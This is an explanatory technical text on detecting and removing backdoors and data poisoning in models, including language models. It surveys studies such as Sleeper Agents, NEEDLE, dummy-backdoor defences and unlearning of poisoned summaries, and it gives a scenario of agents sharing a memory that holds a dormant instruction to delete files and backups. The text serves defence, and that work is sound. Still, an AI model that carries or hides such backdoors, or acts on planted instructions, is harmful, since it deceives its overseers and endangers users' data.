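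Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out:

(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y.

All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ is 0.614. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

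The same approach works on a suspect model if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. When the rule is close to linear, the defender queries the model on several random inputs whose answers combine to give the answer for the input of interest. Each query looks like ordinary data on its own, so it is very unlikely to activate a backdoor that affects few ordinary inputs. This is true even if an attacker chose the input of interest. The result is almost the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, and the defender needs no access to the weights.

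The researchers also proved versions for rules close to a polynomial and for Fourier-heavy functions, which include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features. These conditions concern the true answers, which the attacker does not control, rather than the model. But they are strong, and nobody has shown that useful answers to ordinary-language questions meet them. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

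Simpler ways of removing hidden behaviour have weaker guarantees. The 2022 paper analyses a defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how large they are can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker who targets one input can corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs, making the average wrong too. Their method avoids this by querying random inputs from the whole range of ordinary data.

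Further training is also an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored models on a small clean sample. Attack success on the ConvNet fell from 75% to 5% for traffic signs but stayed above 99% for CIFAR-10.

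### Catching the trigger in use

A defender may not need to judge the whole model in advance if it can check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks an original function and a distribution of inputs, then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

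One defence is to train new predictors on the suspect model's answers. If the attacker altered the model's answer to one input in 100,000 and each predictor learns from 1,000 random inputs, about 99% of the predictors will have no altered answers in their training data. Those predictors learn the original behaviour as well as 1,000 examples allow. To check a new input, the defender has several predictors vote on the answer and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect model's answer.

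Whether this works depends on how complicated the possible functions are. The measure is the VC dimension, *V*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the allowed functions can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. With unlimited computing, the best achievable chance of winning the game is

max(½, 1 − cVε),

where *c* stands for a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. If *V* is 1,000 and the attacker changed one input in a million, Vε is 0.001 and the defender should nearly always win. If the attacker changed one input in a hundred, Vε is 10 and the formula guarantees no more than guessing.

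A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so the general guarantee would apply to a model with billions of weights only if the altered share were well below one in a billion. A backdoor with a very rare trigger could meet that condition. But the new predictors might then need billions of examples, and training them could cost as much as training a replacement model.

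The problem is harder when the defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions. Under standard assumptions about obfuscation, however, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which covers almost any practical program. Decision trees are more hopeful. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree.

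Assuming a random trigger favours the defender. Real attackers can choose a trigger that suits them, so defence may be possible less often in practice than in the game. The impossibility result is more robust, because the defender loses even when the attacker can't choose the trigger.

### What a passed scan is worth

A passed scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor the scanner has found in tests. Suppose an auditor believes a downloaded model has a 1% chance of containing an ordinary backdoor and a 0.1% chance of containing an undetectable one. If the scanner catches 90% of ordinary backdoors and never flags a clean model, a pass reduces the chance of an ordinary backdoor to about 0.1% but leaves the chance of an undetectable one at about 0.1%, because a model with an undetectable backdoor passes as often as a clean model does.

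A better scanner would reduce the first figure further but not the second. The auditor can reduce the second only with evidence from outside the weights, such as who trained the model, who supplied the random numbers and whether anyone else could check those numbers.

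## Whether to repair, roll back or rebuild after a suspected compromise

An operator who suspects that a detector or model is corrupt usually has to keep the network guarded or the service running in the meantime. They can repair the existing model, return to an earlier version, or build a new one, but each option requires something uncorrupted to work from.

| Option | What must be clean or known | Main cost | How to check success |
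|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The trigger, the attacker's aim or a list of bad examples, and some clean test data | Part of the corruption may remain, and the model may lose ability | Test for the known bad behaviour |
| Roll back | A version from before the compromise, and the date of the compromise | Everything learned since then | Run the old version on attacks discovered later |
| Rebuild | New data, the tools that process it and any base model | Time and computing | Plant harmless imitations of attacks and count the alarms |

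### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to train the model further on good examples. But *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that planted backdoors could persist through ordinary safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Persistence varies, though, and in Souly and colleagues' study a backdoor that made the model switch to German faded slowly under clean training.

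Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested several repairs on newer models. They planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. A negative loss means the model improved.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
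|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | no | 69% | 65% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| CROW | no | 5% | 63% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | no | 38% | 28% | −1.6% | −3.9% |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | yes | 29% | 30% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| NEEDLE | yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors and left others almost intact, so its averages combine results that differ by more than 40 percentage points. No repair that can be done without knowing the trigger was reliable on both models.

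NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, edits the weights directly. It measures a layer's average activations with and without the trigger and takes the difference between them as the backdoor's direction, *b*, scaled to length 1. In its simplest form, the edit to the layer's output weights W is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

Then bᵀW′ is zero, so the layer can no longer add anything in direction b. This direction overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, the simple edit raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full method, which protects four refusal directions, limited the rise to 6 points. A defender can use the method only after finding the trigger, for example with a scanner like Microsoft's.

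*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires defenders to know only the attacker's aim. They plant a second backdoor with the same aim and a trigger they choose, then train the model to answer safely when that trigger appears. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, probably because both use similar internal changes to produce the same behaviour. The researchers tested the method on backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Attack success fell from 84% to 1% when the unknown trigger was a string of letters, from 93% to 7% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 2% when it was a sentence structure. Training on refusals without the dummy backdoor left attack success at 58%, 88% and 24% respectively.

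A dummy with a different aim did not reliably work, and the researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to ignore one backdoor also removed others.

A repair can also miss the part of the model that holds the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two repair methods against a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Neither method can directly change that layer. Safe LoRA did not reduce the attack's success, and Antidote, which deletes selected weights, reduced it markedly in only two of nine combinations of model and task.

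### Unlearning bad examples

If the training data is available, a defender can try to reverse the effect of particular examples. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, did this for models that summarise documents. They poisoned the fine-tuning data with summaries that reversed an article's tone, added abuse, changed a fact or skewed the portrayal of a social group. The attack had no trigger, so the models misbehaved on ordinary articles. The repair has three steps:

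1. Estimate how much each training example affected the model's errors on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the fifth with the most influence.
2. Within that fifth, flag summaries that show signs of any of the four attacks.
3. Train the model in reverse on the flagged examples for up to 50 steps, stopping early if it gets noticeably worse on clean documents.

Normal training changes the weights to reduce the error on an example. The reverse step increases it:

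θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α Σ ∇L,

where θ stands for the weights, α is a small step size and ∇L is the direction in which the error on a flagged example rises fastest.

The researchers tested nine models on six datasets. The table gives averages with 10% of the data poisoned. Recovery is the share of poisoned cases in which the bad behaviour disappeared.

| Method | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 100% | 18 minutes |
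| Unlearning | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
| SISA with ten shards | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
| Deleting the most affected weights | 70.0% | 8 minutes |

Unlearning barely changed the quality of ordinary summaries. As a side effect, the poisoning had made the models copy more sentences from the article, and unlearning largely reversed this.

Thota and Nilizadeh's claim that their method uses four to six times less computation than full retraining is harder to accept. Estimating influence added 14 minutes, for a total of 28, while retraining without the flagged examples would need the same estimates and take 32. The saving could be real for larger models, where estimation took three hours and unlearning about 8 minutes, while each retraining took several hours.

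The most influential fifth of examples contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the attack. The reported recall was often higher than this, so it probably counts only the poisoned examples within that fifth. If so, detection missed a substantial share of the poison, which makes the perfect score for retraining surprising unless that comparison removed all the poison.

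When an attacker spread the poison evenly across levels of influence, recall fell from 90% to 74%. The paper gives recovery under such attacks as 78–82% in one place and 89–91% in another. It also suggests that a defender without clean data could use the least influential examples instead, but this assumes that poison is always influential, and this attack deliberately puts some of it among the less influential examples.

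### Retraining when some poison remains

Retraining from scratch removes an example's influence completely, but only if the developer knows that the example is bad. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor using 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, to simulate different levels of detection, and retrained the model. Retraining gave no improvement until they removed at least 80%. With 100 poisoned images left in the data, the new model could learn the backdoor again.

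Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which needs less computation, worked with only 10% of the poison identified. It finds weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. The backdoor depended heavily on a few such weights, so 50 examples were enough to locate them. The repair lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points. SSD failed completely when the corruption was swapped labels for cats and dogs, whose effect was spread over many weights. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

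Retraining is not always safer than repair. A developer who has found most of the poisoned data can retrain without it, but if they have found only a small sample of a triggered backdoor, a targeted repair may work better.

### Training in shards

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a way to retrain with less computation. As in Levine and Feizi's method, the developer trains a separate model on each part of the data, called a shard, and combines the models' predictions by vote. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving the weights before adding each slice. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, starting from the weights saved before the slice containing that example was added.

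With ten shards, removing one example means retraining on at most a tenth of the data. Removing several usually affects several shards. If *K* bad examples are spread at random over *S* shards containing N examples in total, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K.

| Bad examples, spread over ten shards | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
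| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 250 | practically 100% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the chance that any of the ten shards contains none of them is less than one in a billion, so the developer has to retrain all ten. Retraining each shard only from its first poisoned slice doesn't save much either, because each shard would contain about 25 of the documents and the earliest would usually be near the beginning.

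Using more shards is impractical because halving the retraining work for 250 documents would take about 360 shards, and *Machine Unlearning* reports accuracy losses of more than five percentage points beyond 20 shards, even on simple tasks. Grouping the data by supplier would help more. If all 250 documents came from one supplier, they would be in one shard, and the developer could retrain only that shard's model.

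### Dating the compromise

Rolling back avoids the search for individual bad records, but the operator has to know when the compromise began. Investigators usually work backwards from the first sign of trouble through login records, file dates and network logs. The intruder may have arrived before the earliest trace they find. Intruders can also alter logs on the machines they control, so copies stored elsewhere are better evidence.

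An operator can also search saved versions of the detector for the first one that misses the newly discovered attack. With 52 weekly versions, the operator can test a middle one, move to the earlier half if it misses the attack or the later half if it catches it, and keep halving the range. Six tests are enough, provided that every version after the first failure also misses the attack.

This method can date the compromise too late when the poisoning was slow. In the earlier example of weekly retraining, the version from the fourth retraining is the first to miss the attack reading of 160. An operator who rolled back one version would restore a threshold of almost 160 instead of the correct 130. Comparing the thresholds of all versions would reveal the earlier increases.

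### When the window contains no clean days

Many detectors learn from a rolling window of recent data. Suppose a detector retrains every day on the previous 90 days, and an intruder has been present for 120 days.

| Version trained | Days in its window with the intruder present | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days ago | 0 | 0% |
| 100 days ago | 20 | 22% |
| 75 days ago | 45 | 50% |
| 30 days ago | 90 | 100% |
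| Today | 90 | 100% |

Rolling back by a month would not help, because that version also learned only from days when the intruder was present. If the operator keeps just 90 days of records, it has no clean days to retrain on. A full clean window would need records between 120 and 210 days old. In general, the operator needs records going back at least as far as the intruder's stay plus the length of the window. A dated archive can supply these records. Alternatively, the operator can reinstall a copy of the detector saved before the intruder arrived.

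The old version may no longer suit the system it monitors. Suppose a new machine has raised the sensor's normal average from 100 to 110, with the standard deviation still at 10. The old threshold of 130 is now two standard deviations above the average instead of three. If the readings follow a bell curve and arrive once a second, false alarms rise from about 120 a day to nearly 2,000.

The operator will want to update the restored detector with recent data, but this can bring the poison back. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, explain that new legitimate behaviour and poisoned records both look unlike the old training data. A tool that detects changes in normal behaviour may therefore pass poisoned records on for retraining.

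One proposed method adds random noise to each record and measures how much the model's output changes. Noise can break a trigger and reverse the model's decision, so the output should change most for poisoned records. The noise must be strong enough to break the trigger without disturbing every record. Preliminary results on network traffic and Android software were encouraging, but the method is designed to detect triggers and might miss a slow rise in ordinary readings.

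### Rebuilding without bringing the corruption back

An operator who reuses nothing from the old system can rebuild it without knowing when the compromise began. For a detector, the operator must also collect a new baseline under supervision. The operator reinstalls the machines from trusted media, replaces passwords and keys, and has staff log their work so that someone can account for unusual activity. The main drawback is the delay, since a 90-day baseline takes 90 days to collect, and it would include only about three monthly backups. In the meantime, the operator can run an older version of the detector if its false alarms are tolerable.

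Rebuilding a model means retraining it on data from vetted sources. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that it is risky to reuse the old dataset after deleting only the poison that someone happened to find. A smaller dataset from suppliers the developer can check may be safer, although the new model may be less capable.

Old tools can reintroduce corruption even when the new data is clean at its source. If the operator screens new records with the old detector, the detector will pass activity like the intruder's. If a developer fine-tunes the same corrupted base model again, the new model will inherit its backdoor. After the SolarWinds attack, a customer who reinstalled an affected release would have restored malicious code that carried a valid signature. At some point the operator has to trust a tool without checking it, as Thompson's compiler showed.

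AI agents have more places where corruption can remain. In an illustrative scenario, Matsuoka describes a company whose agents share a memory containing a dormant instruction to delete files and backups. Replacing the model would not remove that instruction, and replacing the memory would not remove any malicious plugin. If the agents can write to the backups, a rollback may restore the instruction, and agents that haven't been cleaned may pass it back to the rebuilt ones. The company would have to rebuild the model, memory and plugins together and block the agents' credentials from accessing the backups. Matsuoka found no public report of the complete scenario.

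### Seeded tests

An operator can use a seeded test to estimate how many attacks a detector misses. Someone inserts harmless imitations of attacks into live or recorded data, keeps a private list of them, and counts how many the detector flags.

If the restored detector flags 54 of 60 imitations, its estimated false negative rate is 10%, with a 95% range of about 5% to 20%. If it also found nine real attacks over the same period, the best estimate of the true number of attacks is 9 / 0.9, or ten. This assumes that real attacks are as easy to detect as the imitations. Even if the detector had flagged all 60 imitations, the false negative rate could be as high as about 5%.

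The imitations should vary in strength. A sensor detector with a threshold of 150 would flag every imitation at 160, and the operator might not notice that the threshold should be 130. Adding imitations at 135, 145 and 155 would reveal that the detector misses those below 150. The operator should run the same test on the suspect detector to check that the repair made a difference. The operator should then remove the imitations from the records, because the detector may otherwise learn them as normal when it next retrains.

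A seeded test provides little evidence about attacks unlike the imitations. It will also miss a backdoor unless one of the imitations contains the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues' experiment illustrates a related risk for repaired models, although they designed it to remove backdoors rather than to test repairs. In the Shakespearean-style case, their own dummy backdoor no longer worked on any of the 99 test prompts after the repair, but the unknown backdoor still worked on seven.
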